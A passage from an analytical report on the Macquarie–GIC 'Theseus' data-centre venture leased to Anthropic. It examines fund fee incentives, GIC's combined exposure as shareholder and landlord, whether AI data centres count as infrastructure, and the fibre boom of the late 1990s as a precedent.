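It has not published a target return either, but the Applied Digital deal offers a rough guide. If Macquarie's clients could get a 12.75% dividend on preferred equity, they would normally want more for ordinary equity, which is riskier. In the worked example, an owner who kept the building for a 20-year lease, after which it was worthless, earned about 12% a year before Macquarie's fees. That would be too little by this standard, so the funds would need a higher rent, cheaper construction or a profitable sale.

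Macquarie's clients may need a sale before a 20-year lease ends, because many infrastructure funds have to return their clients' money after ten or twelve years. GIC has no such deadline. Macquarie's clients therefore depend more on what the next buyer will pay, and the two owners could disagree about when to sell.

### Who loses if a project fails

Critics object that fund managers gain from investing money while their clients bear most of the losses. Macquarie's figures give some idea of the imbalance. It has A$3.0 billion of its own money in private-markets funds, equal to about 1.4% of what clients have with it. The table applies that share, the average base fee and the 20% performance fee to a project in which clients invest $100 million and which the fund sells after five years. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the example assumes no catch-up.

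| Fund receives from the sale | Clients' gain or loss after fees | Macquarie's fees | Gain or loss on Macquarie's own stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | +82.1 | 12.9 | +1.3 |
| 147 | +43.7 | 3.3 | +0.7 |
| 100 | −3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 0 | −103.3 | 3.3 | −1.4 |

Macquarie's fees are larger than the loss on its own stake, even if the project loses everything. It must pay staff and other costs out of those fees, so it would not necessarily make a profit.

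The performance fee can also reward a manager for taking risks. Suppose Macquarie could choose between a project certain to bring in $147 million and one with an equal chance of bringing in $195 million or $99 million. Both average $147 million, but Macquarie would earn no performance fee on the safe project and an average of $4.8 million on the risky one. Borrowing more against a data centre has a similar effect.

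Macquarie replies that it invests alongside its clients, which it calls "alignment of interests" and describes as a longstanding feature of its business. But the group's stake averages 1.4%, which is too small to change its financial incentives much. It may invest a larger share in Theseus, but it has not said so. GIC probably protects the clients better, since it will own part of the platform and so has good reason to question a bad project.

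Macquarie's reputation gives it a stronger reason to be careful. It depends on raising new funds, and a public failure with a tenant as famous as Anthropic would make the next fund harder to raise. But the long wait for results weakens this incentive. Macquarie held Aligned for eight years, and a manager may raise another fund or two before clients learn how a project like that has turned out.

Some rules also delay the rewards. Wikramanayake said that the group considers the risk of reversal "across the whole fund" before it records a performance fee. This stops it from reporting the income too early, but it does not oblige anyone to pay money back. Clients can reclaim performance fees after later losses wipe out the profit only if the fund's contract has a clawback clause. Such contracts are normally private, and it is not known whether those for the funds behind Theseus include this clause.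 Staff receive part of their pay in Macquarie Group shares that they cannot sell at once, and in May the board planned to buy about A$740 million of shares to give them. However, the share price depends on the whole group, so one failed data centre would barely move it.

Calculating the performance fee on a whole fund may be the most useful protection. If one of two risky projects like those above succeeds and the other fails, together they bring in $294 million on $200 million of clients' money. That is almost exactly 8% a year, so a fund that owned both would pay almost no performance fee. If the clients had invested in each project separately, they would still owe Macquarie $9.6 million for the successful one.

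Macquarie earned performance fees on Aligned from both a fund and co-investors who had bought into that company alone. If it finances Theseus the same way, clients in a broad fund could offset losses at Theseus against gains elsewhere before paying a performance fee. Co-investors in Theseus alone could offset losses at one site only against gains at another, and all the sites would have the same main tenant.

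## Why GIC takes part, and its double exposure to Anthropic

Unlike Macquarie, which invests for many clients, GIC invests only for the government of Singapore. GIC also owns a large stake in Anthropic, so its rent from Theseus and the value of its shares will both depend on Anthropic.

### A mandate to beat inflation

The government requires GIC to preserve and increase the "international purchasing power" of Singapore's reserves, meaning the amount of goods and services they can buy around the world. GIC therefore judges itself mainly by its average yearly return above global inflation over the past 20 years. That return was 3.4% at the end of March 2026, according to GIC's *Report on the Management of the Government's Portfolio* (2026). Before subtracting inflation, the return was 5.6% a year in US dollars, enough to triple the money in 20 years and almost double what it could buy.

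The Standard (2026) reported that the 3.4% was down from 3.8% a year earlier and was the lowest since 2020. A rolling 20-year average can fall because a strong early year drops out, even if the latest year was not bad. But GIC's recent returns were low too, at 3.6% a year before inflation over the past five years. Its chief executive, Lim Chow Kiat, said, "We wanted to focus on diversification, and we took less risk."

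GIC now has some reason to look for higher returns. If Theseus returned close to the 12% a year in the worked example, it could raise GIC's average return without relying on the stock market.

Singapore's public services depend partly on GIC's investment returns. The constitution lets the government spend up to half of the long-term real return it expects on its net investments, which include the money at GIC, the central bank and Temasek, a separate state investment company. The government approves GIC's overall mix of investments but does not choose individual ones, so GIC's managers are responsible for the decision to join Theseus.

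### Why long-lived buildings suit GIC

In March 2026, GIC had 22% of its portfolio in real assets, which include property, infrastructure and commodities. It expects these assets to protect it against inflation and to move less with the stock market than its other investments. It also expects government bonds to offer less protection than they used to, because high inflation tends to make bonds and shares fall together. GIC notes that investors now expect software companies to be worth less in the long run than companies with physical assets, which are less likely to become obsolete.

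GIC mainly looks for private infrastructure assets with predictable income and protection against inflation. It prefers mature assets in developed countries and accepts more risk for growth in emerging markets. Theseus only partly fits these preferences. A long lease would make the income predictable, but Theseus will start with undeveloped sites in a developed country.

Protection against inflation is also uncertain if the escalator is fixed. If inflation were 5%, the 12% return from a 20-year lease would be worth about 7% a year in real terms, still far above GIC's average, but the 5% return from a 15-year lease would leave no real gain.

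Theseus will also add to GIC's exposure to the Americas, its largest region, which made up 53% of the portfolio in March. GIC warns of unpredictable American policy and rising public debt. It measures its performance by international purchasing power, so if the dollar fell, rent paid in dollars would be worth less to it. Shifting investment elsewhere is difficult because few other markets are as large or as easy to trade in.

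GIC has built data centres with a partner before. In 2019 it agreed to form a European venture worth more than $1 billion with Equinix, an American data-centre operator. In October 2024 the two companies and the Canadian pension investor CPP Investments agreed to raise more than $15 billion for large sites in the United States. GIC and CPP would each own 37.5% of that venture, and Equinix 25%.

In both the American venture and Theseus, GIC shares the cost of new sites with another big investor. But Equinix builds for several of the largest cloud companies, while Theseus will build for Anthropic. Equinix also agreed to supply a quarter of the equity itself, whereas Macquarie will mostly invest its clients' money.

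GIC has no deadline for selling, but it may not want to keep a site for the whole lease. Lim wrote that GIC treats moving money out of "maturing positions" as a core skill, so it could agree with Macquarie's clients to sell a finished data centre early if the price were good.

### The new framework and the AI categories

On 1 April 2026 GIC began to replace the investment framework it had used since 2013, which set separate ranges for narrow types of investment, such as listed and unlisted shares. The new framework has three broad groups, named after what GIC expects to drive their returns: equities for growth, fixed income for income, and real assets for protection against inflation. GIC's managers can now move money more freely within each group.

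GIC has not said which group or department will hold Theseus, but it presumably belongs in real assets, while Anthropic shares belong in equities. The two investments would then appear under different drivers of return, even though both depend heavily on Anthropic's growth. The new groups help with planning a whole portfolio, but they can hide this kind of overlap.

GIC also sorts its AI investments into three categories. "Enablers" build what AI needs, such as chips, networks and energy systems. "Monetisers" sell AI products and services, and "adopters" use AI to improve an existing business. In each category, GIC looks for companies with a lasting advantage over competitors, capable managers, and early successes that lead to further ones.

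A data-centre owner is clearly an enabler. But GIC also counts the developers of large language models as enablers, so Anthropic and Theseus fall into the same category. (Anthropic sells products too, so it could equally count as a monetiser.)

GIC favours investing in enablers because it believes that AI is short of computing power, electricity, grid connections and cooling, and that whoever supplies them can earn good returns for years. It thinks it is too early to pick long-term winners among the companies that apply or adopt AI. Macquarie Group makes a similar case for owning data centres without picking a winner. But GIC has picked Anthropic, which its head of private equity, Choo Yong Cheen, described in February as "the clear category leader in enterprise AI". Theseus fits that belief, so it offers GIC little protection if the belief is wrong.

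### GIC's shares in Anthropic

GIC bought its shares in three funding rounds in less than a year, each at a much higher price than the last. This table shows the rounds and the stock-market listing that followed:

| Round | Total raised | Anthropic's value | GIC's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | "Significant investment" |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Led with the investment firm Coatue |
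| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | One of six co-leaders, behind four lead investors |
| Listing, November 2026 | $81 billion | $1.5 trillion | Intends to stay invested |

The details of the first two rounds come mainly from GIC (2026) and those of the third from Anthropic (2026). GIC has not published how much it paid. Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, puts the total at more than $4.5 billion and GIC's stake after the listing at about 1%.

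These two figures are consistent. If GIC had paid $1.5 billion in each round, it would own about 1.2% after dilution from later rounds and the listing, and slightly less after shares for staff. A 1% stake was worth about $15 billion at the offer price. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day (Chong, 2026, *‘IPO and beyond’*), which would make the stake worth almost $18 billion, nearly four times what GIC reportedly paid.

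Most of that gain must come from the earlier purchases. At the offer price, a dollar invested in Series F had become nearly $7, while a dollar invested in Series H had become about $1.50. GIC's stake could lose a lot of value before GIC lost money on it overall, but a much smaller fall would cause a loss on the shares GIC bought in May.

Chris Emanuel, who runs GIC's technology investment group, said in November that the fund was one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Le Fil IA, he decided to invest after a lunch in early 2025 where Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, showed him how better models led more businesses to adopt them.

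GIC has other ties to Anthropic. In May 2026 it was one of the backers of a new company that Anthropic, Blackstone and others set up to help businesses use Claude (GIC, 2026). GIC's staff also use Claude, alongside OpenAI's GPT models, for research and analysis. These ties are probably small financially, but they give GIC several ways to see how its future tenant is doing.

### Yeo's warning and circular financing

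GIC published its annual report on 24 July 2026, 17 days before the Theseus announcement. Its chief investment officer, Bryan Yeo, told journalists that the capital flowing into AI was "the largest market risk factor out there", ahead of any country, industry or sector. According to *GIC bullish on AI but warns of capital concentration* (Low and Pillai, 2026), he described it as a single, highly correlated risk. He meant that many AI investments could lose value together, even if they looked different.

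Yeo called AI "genuinely transformative" and did not argue against investing in it. He said that GIC checks its total exposure, what makes it up, and how closely the parts move together. If GIC applies this check to Anthropic, it will count its exposure through the leases together with its shares. GIC also tests its portfolio against extreme market conditions, and one of its board committees pays particular attention to large individual investments. GIC has not published a limit on its exposure to a single company.

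In its annual report, GIC lists circular financing, in which money comes back to the investor who supplied it, among the risks to the AI boom. Amazon, for example, owns Anthropic shares, and Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026. Investment, sales and share prices can support one another as they rise and then fall together.

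GIC is in a similar position, since it has bought shares from Anthropic and will receive part of the rent that Anthropic pays to Theseus. But the reported $4.5 billion it paid for the shares is only about 4% of the $108 billion that Anthropic raised in the three rounds, and Anthropic also has income from customers, so the rent would be almost as secure if GIC had never bought them. A more serious concern is that Anthropic may need other investors' money to pay its bills, and those investors could all lose confidence at once.

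### If Anthropic thrives, stagnates or fails

If Anthropic thrives, its shareholders can gain many times what they paid, while a landlord receives only the agreed rent, although it may also get to build more sites. If Anthropic stops growing but can still pay its bills, its shares would probably fall sharply because buyers have paid for growth, but the rent would stay the same. If Anthropic fails, the shares could become worthless and the rent could stop.

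The table compares $100 million in Anthropic shares with $100 million of equity in the 100 MW building from the worked example. It shows what each would be worth after five years, in millions of dollars. The building figures include the rent left for the owners after interest. The share price changes are invented.

| Anthropic's future | Shares | Building | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrives: shares triple, buyers accept a 7% capitalisation rate | 300 | 258 | 558 |
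| Stagnates: shares fall by 60%, buyers want 9% | 40 | 163 | 203 |
| Fails after two years: a new tenant pays 30% less, buyers want 9% | 0 | 36 | 36 |

The building protects GIC only if Anthropic stagnates. In that case, the profit on the building makes up for the loss on the shares, and GIC ends with slightly more than the $200 million it invested. If Anthropic thrives, GIC does well from both and needs no protection. If Anthropic fails, GIC loses more than 80% of its money, even on the generous assumption that the new tenant moves in at once. If GIC had owned a similar building with an unrelated tenant that kept paying, it would still have had the $258 million.

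Anthropic may also fail if it merely stops growing, because it is signing leases for the computing power it expects to need and may be unable to pay for them without that growth. The more likely this is, the less Theseus diversifies GIC's stake.

### The landlord's advantages

GIC could reply that Anthropic's failure would hurt a landlord much less than a shareholder. Anthropic has to pay its rent before it can distribute anything to shareholders, and a landlord still has a building if the tenant goes bankrupt. Creditors could also take over a bankrupt Anthropic, leaving the old shareholders with nothing, and keep running its service and paying for the data centres it needs. Theseus could then receive its full rent after GIC's shares had become worthless.

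This advantage has limits. A bankrupt American company can keep the leases it wants and give up the rest, and it can threaten to leave to get a lower rent. The law also caps what a landlord can claim for future rent. If Anthropic gave up a 20-year lease after two years, the cap would be about 2.7 years' rent ($290 million in the worked example). Theseus would normally share whatever money was left with other unsecured creditors.

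GIC would also be the landlord only indirectly, as an owner of the project. It would rank ahead of Anthropic's shareholders but behind the project's lenders for any money recovered from Anthropic.

The chance to let the site again may be worth more than the legal claim. In the example, the owners would be no worse off if a new tenant started paying the full rent immediately and buyers still accepted a 7% rate. That could happen if Anthropic lost its customers to a competitor, because the competitor would need more computing power. The building would then keep its value even though GIC's shares in Anthropic fell.

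In a slump across the whole AI industry, though, other possible tenants would be cutting back too. Theseus can therefore protect GIC if it has backed the wrong AI company, provided the building suits another tenant, but it gives much less protection against the risk that Yeo described.

### GIC's interests in a rent dispute

GIC is both a shareholder in Anthropic and its landlord, which creates a conflict of interest, though normally a small one. If GIC owned 40% of a project and 1% of Anthropic, an extra $10 million of rent would bring it $4 million as an owner and cost it about $0.1 million as a shareholder. It therefore has a strong incentive to ask for a high rent.

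The conflict could grow if Anthropic were in financial trouble and asked its landlords for lower rents. On the worked example's figures, a 30% rent cut on one gigawatt would cost a 40% owner about $130 million a year. If the cut helped Anthropic survive, it might also preserve the value of GIC's shares, which are worth billions. Macquarie's clients would bear a similar cost without a shareholding to protect, unless they had bought Anthropic shares elsewhere. The partners would need rules on who decides about rent cuts, and they have not published any.

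### How much GIC could lose

GIC does not publish the size of its portfolio. The Standard cites an outside estimate of $936 billion, which would make an $18 billion stake in Anthropic just under 2% of the total.

Theseus would probably add less than that. In the worked example, a gigawatt needs $3.6 billion of equity, so GIC would pay $1.8 billion if it supplied half. Theseus would have to build almost ten gigawatts before GIC had as much money in the data centres as in the shares. At three gigawatts, GIC's total exposure would be about $23 billion, or 2.5% of the estimated portfolio.

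GIC could afford to lose all of it, though the loss would be embarrassing. It would lower GIC's 20-year return by only about 0.13 percentage points a year, and the portfolio's value often changes by more than 2.5% in a single year.

The bigger danger is that GIC would probably lose money on other investments at the same time. It also owns shares in large cloud and chip companies, and a slump severe enough to ruin Anthropic would hurt them too. Temasek, which also invested in Anthropic's Series H round, had 6% of its portfolio in AI in July and aimed for as much as 15% by 2031. GIC doesn't publish a comparable figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Singapore's reserves would fall in value along with Theseus.

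## Whether AI data centres are infrastructure: the case for and the case against

Macquarie will invest in Theseus mostly through infrastructure funds, and GIC presumably counts it as a real asset. Both labels suggest a steadier investment than shares in a technology company. They also affect a finished site's value, because buyers who regard a building as infrastructure accept a lower return and so pay more for it.

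### What investors mean by infrastructure

Investors use the word "infrastructure" for assets that provide an essential service and that competitors would find hard to copy. The assets last for decades. A long contract or a regulator fixes most of the income, which rises with inflation and falls little in a recession. According to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, investors mostly buy infrastructure to diversify their portfolios and to match long-term obligations such as pensions.

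Few assets meet every part of the definition, so investors grade them by risk. The return targets below come from With Intelligence's *Infrastructure Strategies Taxonomy*. The descriptions also draw on *The Spectrum of Infrastructure Assets*, by the investment consultants Benham, Bacon and colleagues (2025).

| Grade | Typical asset | Target return per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Operating asset with regulated or long-contracted income | 6–10% |
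| Core-plus | Similar, with some expansion or slightly more risk | 10–12% |
| Value-add | Existing asset that needs expansion or improvement | 12–18% |
| Opportunistic | New construction, or income that depends on market prices | 18% or more |

Fund managers apply these labels loosely. Brookfield, which runs infrastructure funds, warns that they are less precise in infrastructure than in property and can mislead. Benham and colleagues add that a digital asset in a rich country may "look core on paper" but carry large market and technology risks.

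A project's risk grade can also change as it matures. Theseus will start with undeveloped land, which makes it opportunistic, although a lease signed before construction would reduce the risk. Once a site is open and the tenant is paying rent, the owners could offer it to buyers who want core or core-plus assets.

The owners' profit depends heavily on whether those buyers agree. Suppose the owners in the worked example put in their $360 million two years before the building opens, collect $45 million a year for three years, and then sell:

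| Capitalisation rate the buyer wants | Owners' return per year | Grade with a similar target |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 19% | Opportunistic |
| 8% | 13% | Value-add |
| 9% | 7% | Core |

At 9%, the owners have taken the risks of new construction for the return of a water utility.

### How infrastructure has performed

Research on infrastructure assets is mostly favourable. MacKinnon's *Infrastructure*, a review for an association of property investors, cites a study in which private infrastructure returned 12.3% a year from 2008 to 2019, with smaller swings in value than any other asset it compared except bonds. Private infrastructure may look steadier than it is, because valuers estimate its price only a few times a year. Another study in the review, covering market shocks between 2000 and 2022, found that infrastructure fell along with shares in the big downturns, but much less, and that investors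 needed a varied portfolio to get the full protection.

The evidence on whether infrastructure protects against inflation is mixed. Infrastructure gives some protection in developed countries, but inflation also tends to raise interest rates, which lowers the value of any asset whose income cannot rise quickly.

The funds that most investors use have done worse than the assets. Andonov, Kräussl and Rauh (2021), in *Institutional Investors and Infrastructure Investing*, studied closed-end funds, which raise money once and return it within a fixed period. These funds returned 93 cents for every dollar that investors would have had from buying shares at the same times. After a fuller adjustment for risk, the shortfall was about 26 cents per dollar invested.

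The funds did not provide steady income either. They paid investors mostly when markets were strong, because the money came largely from selling assets. A fund that sold an extra 10% of its deals within five years tended to earn 2.6 percentage points more a year. Andonov and colleagues concluded that closed funds do not pass on to investors whatever stability the underlying assets have.

Two papers in MacKinnon's review are more favourable, finding that these funds did somewhat better than listed infrastructure companies. Both this finding and the one comparing the funds with the whole stock market can be true, because the benchmarks are different.

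These results matter more for Macquarie's clients than for GIC, which has no deadline for selling. The clients will probably also pay more if they invest through a closed fund. MacKinnon cites research that puts the yearly cost of direct investment at 0.46% and that of closed funds about 1.6 percentage points higher.

Data centres have so far earned much more than ordinary infrastructure. Closed funds' investments in them returned 23.8% a year from 2011, according to MSCI's *The Rise and Concentration Risk of Data Centers in Private Markets* (2026). IPE Real Assets gives MSCI's figures for private infrastructure (12.5%) and listed shares (10.1%) over the same period. Supporters can fairly say that investors who stayed away out of worry missed large gains. But 23.8% is an opportunistic return earned during a boom, and it is weak evidence of how a leased building would perform in a slump.

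Some of the gain also exists only on paper. The property investor Zsolt Kohalmi says in Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Is it time to embrace digital infrastructure?* that pension plans are split on digital infrastructure, partly because it is "relatively new and untested" and few investors have sold. Macquarie is an exception, having sold both AirTrunk and Aligned.

### An AI data centre beside a toll road and a power grid

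The table compares typical assets of four kinds. Individual contracts can differ a good deal.

| Criterion | Toll road | Regulated power grid | Data centre with many tenants | AI data centre with one tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential service | Usually, though some drivers have another route | Yes | Yes, for many businesses | Yes for the tenant, but its customers can often switch to another AI company |
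| Barriers to entry | Government concession | Legal monopoly | Power, land and network links | Power and land, but competitors can build elsewhere |
| Income | Depends on traffic | Set by a regulator | Many contracts, ending at different times | One long lease |
| Inflation | Tolls often rise with prices | Regulator usually allows increases | Frequent chances to change rents | Usually a fixed escalator |
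| Economic cycle | Traffic falls somewhat in a recession | Little effect | Some tenants cut back | Depends on spending on AI |
| Useful life | Decades | Decades | Decades, with upgrades | Decades for the shell, possibly less for the cooling and layout |

An AI data centre with a fixed lease has steadier income than a toll road, at least on paper. The tenant owes the same rent whether its computers are busy or idle, whereas a toll road earns less when people drive less. In terms of income stability, a Theseus site could therefore be closer to core infrastructure than many toll roads are.

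The weakness is that one company owes all the rent. In the worked example, rent could fall by about 42% and still cover the interest. A building with twenty equal tenants would fall short only if nine of them stopped paying at the same time, but here the single tenant's failure would be enough.

The power grid is the least like Theseus. Its customers have no other supplier, and if some of them leave, the regulator can usually let the owner recover its costs from the rest. If Anthropic stopped paying, nobody would make other companies pay more to cover the loss.

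### Full buildings and circular demand

Supporters point first to the shortage of space. According to JLL, at the end of 2025 only 1.4% of data-centre capacity in the main North American markets was vacant, and 92% of the capacity under construction already had a committed user. These figures are central to the argument in Macquarie Asset Management's *What AI can't build* (2026), which the firm published two months before it announced Theseus. Macquarie argues that past technology bubbles involved "infrastructure built speculatively ahead of demand", whereas today demand exceeds supply.

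Grid connections and land are scarce, so a site that has both is more valuable. Other investors are just as enthusiastic. In a discussion published by PEI Group (2025), Ed Diffendal of the investment firm Partners Group expected demand to grow by 25 to 50 gigawatts by 2030 and called this "an immense opportunity for infrastructure investors". Jon Mauck of DigitalBridge, which specialises in digital infrastructure, described a cash return of 6% a year, plus contractual price increases and "the potential for repricing".

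Repricing means setting a new rent when a lease ends. It helps landlords with short leases in a rising market, but a landlord with a 20-year lease has to wait 20 years to reprice, and the new rent could be lower.

Critics reply that full buildings show what tenants have promised to pay, which may differ from what AI users will eventually spend. The European Central Bank wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". In the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) describe 14 circular deals since 2023, in which investors supplied about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. If a company receiving the money got into trouble, its suppliers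 would expect less revenue, and the debt in these deals would lose value.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, explains in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* how the AI industry could build too many data centres even while all of them are full. Companies believe that only a few of them will dominate AI, and each spends heavily to be one of those few, so the industry as a whole can spend more than it will ever earn. Shortages make this worse, because companies sign long contracts early to secure capacity. The BIS warns that disappointing returns could lead to a "protracted investment bust".

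Macquarie responds that even in a disappointing scenario, demand would keep growing, but more slowly. It cites International Energy Agency scenarios in which data centres' electricity use grows by 10.1% a year to 2035 in the main forecast and by 4.9% in the weakest. This is reassuring about the industry's survival but less so about rents. After ten years of growth at 4.9%, demand would be 38% lower than at 10.1%, leaving owners who had built for the faster rate with a lot of empty space.

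The vacancy figures are therefore good evidence that a site opening in the next year or two will find a tenant, but they cannot show what it will be worth in the 2040s, when a 20-year lease would end.

### One tenant and a changing technology

Macquarie gives five reasons why data centres should hold up if AI grows more slowly than expected. Macquarie wrote these reasons about data centres in general, so they are a useful test of Theseus.

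Its first reason is that most revenue comes from contracts of 10 to 15 years, often with take-or-pay clauses and rent increases. Theseus will probably have similar contracts. But 15 years was not long enough in the worked example, where the owner earned only about 5% a year if the site was worthless when the contract ended.

Macquarie also argues that cloud computing, online shopping and other services would keep needing data-centre space. That demand would help Theseus only after Anthropic left, and only if those users wanted a building designed for AI. Another argument is that the main customers are hyperscalers with strong balance sheets. Anthropic is not one of them, so Theseus lacks this protection unless a stronger company provides credit support.

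One remaining reason is that companies must build basic AI capacity before they can earn from it, so a setback would mainly reduce further building. The other is that people keep using more data even in recessions. Both are plausible for the industry, but they don't ensure that a particular AI company keeps its customers.

Even a long lease may give a data centre's owner less security than its length suggests. The BIS notes that outside owners often lease data centres to hyperscalers on long contracts with "embedded exit clauses", and that companies disclose little about the terms. An exit clause would matter more to Theseus than to an owner with several tenants.

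Macquarie largely agrees with the critics about technical change. It says that AI sites without room for more power, advanced cooling and a good location could become "functionally obsolete before the end of their physical life". A rack of computers in an AI data centre can use 50 to 100 kilowatts or more, compared with 5 to 15 in a traditional one, and needs different cooling and often a stronger floor. Macquarie adds that owners of specialised AI campuses in remote places may struggle to find another tenant, and that investments relying on lease renewals carry more risk.

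Supporters can reply that new chips do not make a power connection obsolete, and that an owner can replace cooling equipment. This is a sound argument for owning a well-connected site, if the upgrade costs less than the extra rent it brings, but a much weaker one for owning the chips. In August, according to Infrastructure Investor's *Nvidia’s new ‘investable asset class’ must retain the ‘infra’ in AI infra* (2026), the chip designer Nvidia and its partners pledged $500 billion to make computing power itself an infrastructure investment. But AI chips age too fast to pass the test of a long useful life.

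### Borrowing and hidden concentration

Many of the official warnings concern debt. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which investors set up a separate company to own a data centre, and that company borrows from private lenders. A hyperscaler rents the building, often takes a minority stake, and may guarantee some of the payments. The hyperscaler's rent repays the debt, but most of the debt stays off its balance sheet. The BIS researchers call this "shadow borrowing".

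The rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of future data-centre lease commitments at the five biggest American hyperscalers at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). About two thirds were for leases that had not yet begun. By November 2026 the Bank of England put hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in the summary of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

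Macquarie replied in June that the largest customers could afford it. It cited the rating agency S&P's calculation that five hyperscalers owed on average 0.9 times their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and argued that most of them were paying for growth mainly from their own cash. Oracle, one of the five, owed 3.5 times its earnings. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) had already written in January, in *Financing the AI boom*, that companies would have to shift from cash to debt to fund the investment needed. Macquarie also acknowledged that off-balance-sheet deals make the risk harder to judge.

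In a single week of November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in value, and the Bank of England found only limited effects on other markets. But prices partly recovered soon afterwards, so this shows little about how other markets would respond to a slump that lasts for years.

A higher interest rate at refinancing could hurt Theseus even if Anthropic paid its rent every month. A regulated grid company also has to refinance, but its regulator may let it pass higher interest costs on to customers, which a landlord with a fixed rent cannot do.

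Investors may also own more of this risk than they realise. MSCI counts $122 billion of data-centre investments in private infrastructure, property and equity funds, and warns that all of them depend on demand for computing. Ordinary infrastructure has become more dependent on AI too. In the year to March 2026, MSCI's *Global Private Infrastructure Asset Index* (2026) returned 12.2%, led by the Americas, where data centres were raising demand for electricity.

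Infrastructure funds raised a record $250.7 billion in 2025, more than twice the previous year's total, according to S&P Global's *Growing threat of AI disruption boosts private infrastructure fundraising* (2026). Investors were drawn partly by the safety of physical assets at a time when AI threatened other businesses. An investor who sells software shares for this reason and buys into AI data centres gains some protection if AI succeeds, but would lose more if AI disappoints.

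Singapore's exposure to AI extends beyond GIC's portfolio. Chia Der Jiun, the head of its central bank, has warned that AI-related electronics account for over 70% of this year's growth in Asian exports, according to IntelliNews' *Singapore’s reserve managers GIC, Temasek, MAS deliver long-term returns* (2026). A collapse in AI spending could therefore hurt the region's economy at the same time as Singapore's reserves lost value.

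### The fibre boom of the late 1990s

The BIS compares the AI boom with canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s and the dotcom boom. In each case investors put more money into a real technical breakthrough than it could earn back, and a recession followed. The closest parallel to data centres is the fibre-optic cable that telecom companies laid during the dotcom years.

After the United States opened its telecom market to more competition in 1996, companies laid tens of millions of miles of fibre. Many investors believed internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, when it was doubling roughly every year. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light through one strand, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground. By the early 2000s, most of the new long-distance fibre was unused and the price of capacity had collapsed.

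The first owners and their lenders lost heavily. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July, after an accounting fraud, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Shareholders in both companies lost practically everything, and bondholders got back only part of their money. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel also lost money they had lent customers to buy their products.

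The cables remained useful, and later owners bought them cheaply. Temasek's Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing when it left bankruptcy in 2003. Google bought unused fibre, and cheap capacity helped video streaming and cloud computing grow. Benham and colleagues now class a finished city network with 20-year leases as core or core-plus infrastructure, and a new network built ahead of demand as opportunistic. Many of the people who paid for the fibre had lost their money by the time it became infrastructure.

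The same could happen with a data centre. Suppose the tenant in the worked example fails and the lenders sell the $1.2 billion building for $600 million. The owners lose their $360 million and the lenders lose $240 million. If the buyer then finds a tenant at 30% below the original rent, it earns 12.6% a year without borrowing.

The comparison with fibre fails in several ways, some of which favour Theseus. Its owners will probably have a signed lease before they spend most of the money, whereas many fibre companies built first and looked for customers later. But telecom companies also had contracts with one another, and some swapped capacity to make their sales look larger. A lease would therefore protect Theseus's owners better than a demand forecast only if the tenant's income is real.

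Supply is also harder to expand now. Better equipment at each end of a cable could multiply its capacity without any digging, while each new megawatt of data-centre capacity needs its own electricity and cooling. More efficient chips could still let tenants do the same work in less space, although tenants might use the savings to run more AI instead.

Unused fibre can lie in the ground for years at little cost, but an empty data centre needs maintenance and security, its equipment ages, and its owner may have to keep paying for reserved power. A Theseus site without a tenant could not simply be left idle for ten years until demand caught up, as some of the fibre was.

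### What decides the dispute

Supporters and critics both expect people to keep using data centres, and Macquarie accepts that AI sites carry extra risks. Asset Physics has asked whether an AI bust would split infrastructure into a traditional part and an "infra 2.0" on which investors demand a higher return. Theseus arguably already belongs in the second group, at least until its sites have opened and covered their costs for some years.

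How much higher that return should be depends on whether Anthropic can keep paying the rent, what a site would be worth without it, and who bears the loss if a project fails.

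## Whether Anthropic can pay the rent for the length of the leases

Theseus's owners may need Anthropic to pay rent into the late 2040s, but Anthropic is only about five years old. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Anthropic published detailed accounts in its prospectus of 26 October 2026 and amended them in November. They show that it has a great deal of cash but has promised to spend several times as much on computing.

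### Why Anthropic rents

According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that its customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had, and that it has underestimated its needs before, so it secures buildings before it chooses the chips. Its models run on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so a building it leases today can use whichever chips offer the best value when it opens.

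Buying ten gigawatts of buildings would cost Anthropic $120 billion, excluding chips, at the worked example's $12 million per MW. Renting leaves that money free for chips and research, but it commits Anthropic to fixed payments for many years.

Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They also compete with it, own shares in it and buy its products (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). When chips are scarce, they could serve themselves first. Anthropic hopes to depend on them less through Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips itself. The first Direct site opened this year, and Anthropic expects the programme to take a growing share of its spending on computing.

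The chip leases last five years and will cost Anthropic $125.2 billion before interest. A building lease may last 20 years. Anthropic would have to replace the chips about three times in that period to keep the building in use, and it would owe the rent even if it stopped replacing them.

### Profit, cash and the share sale

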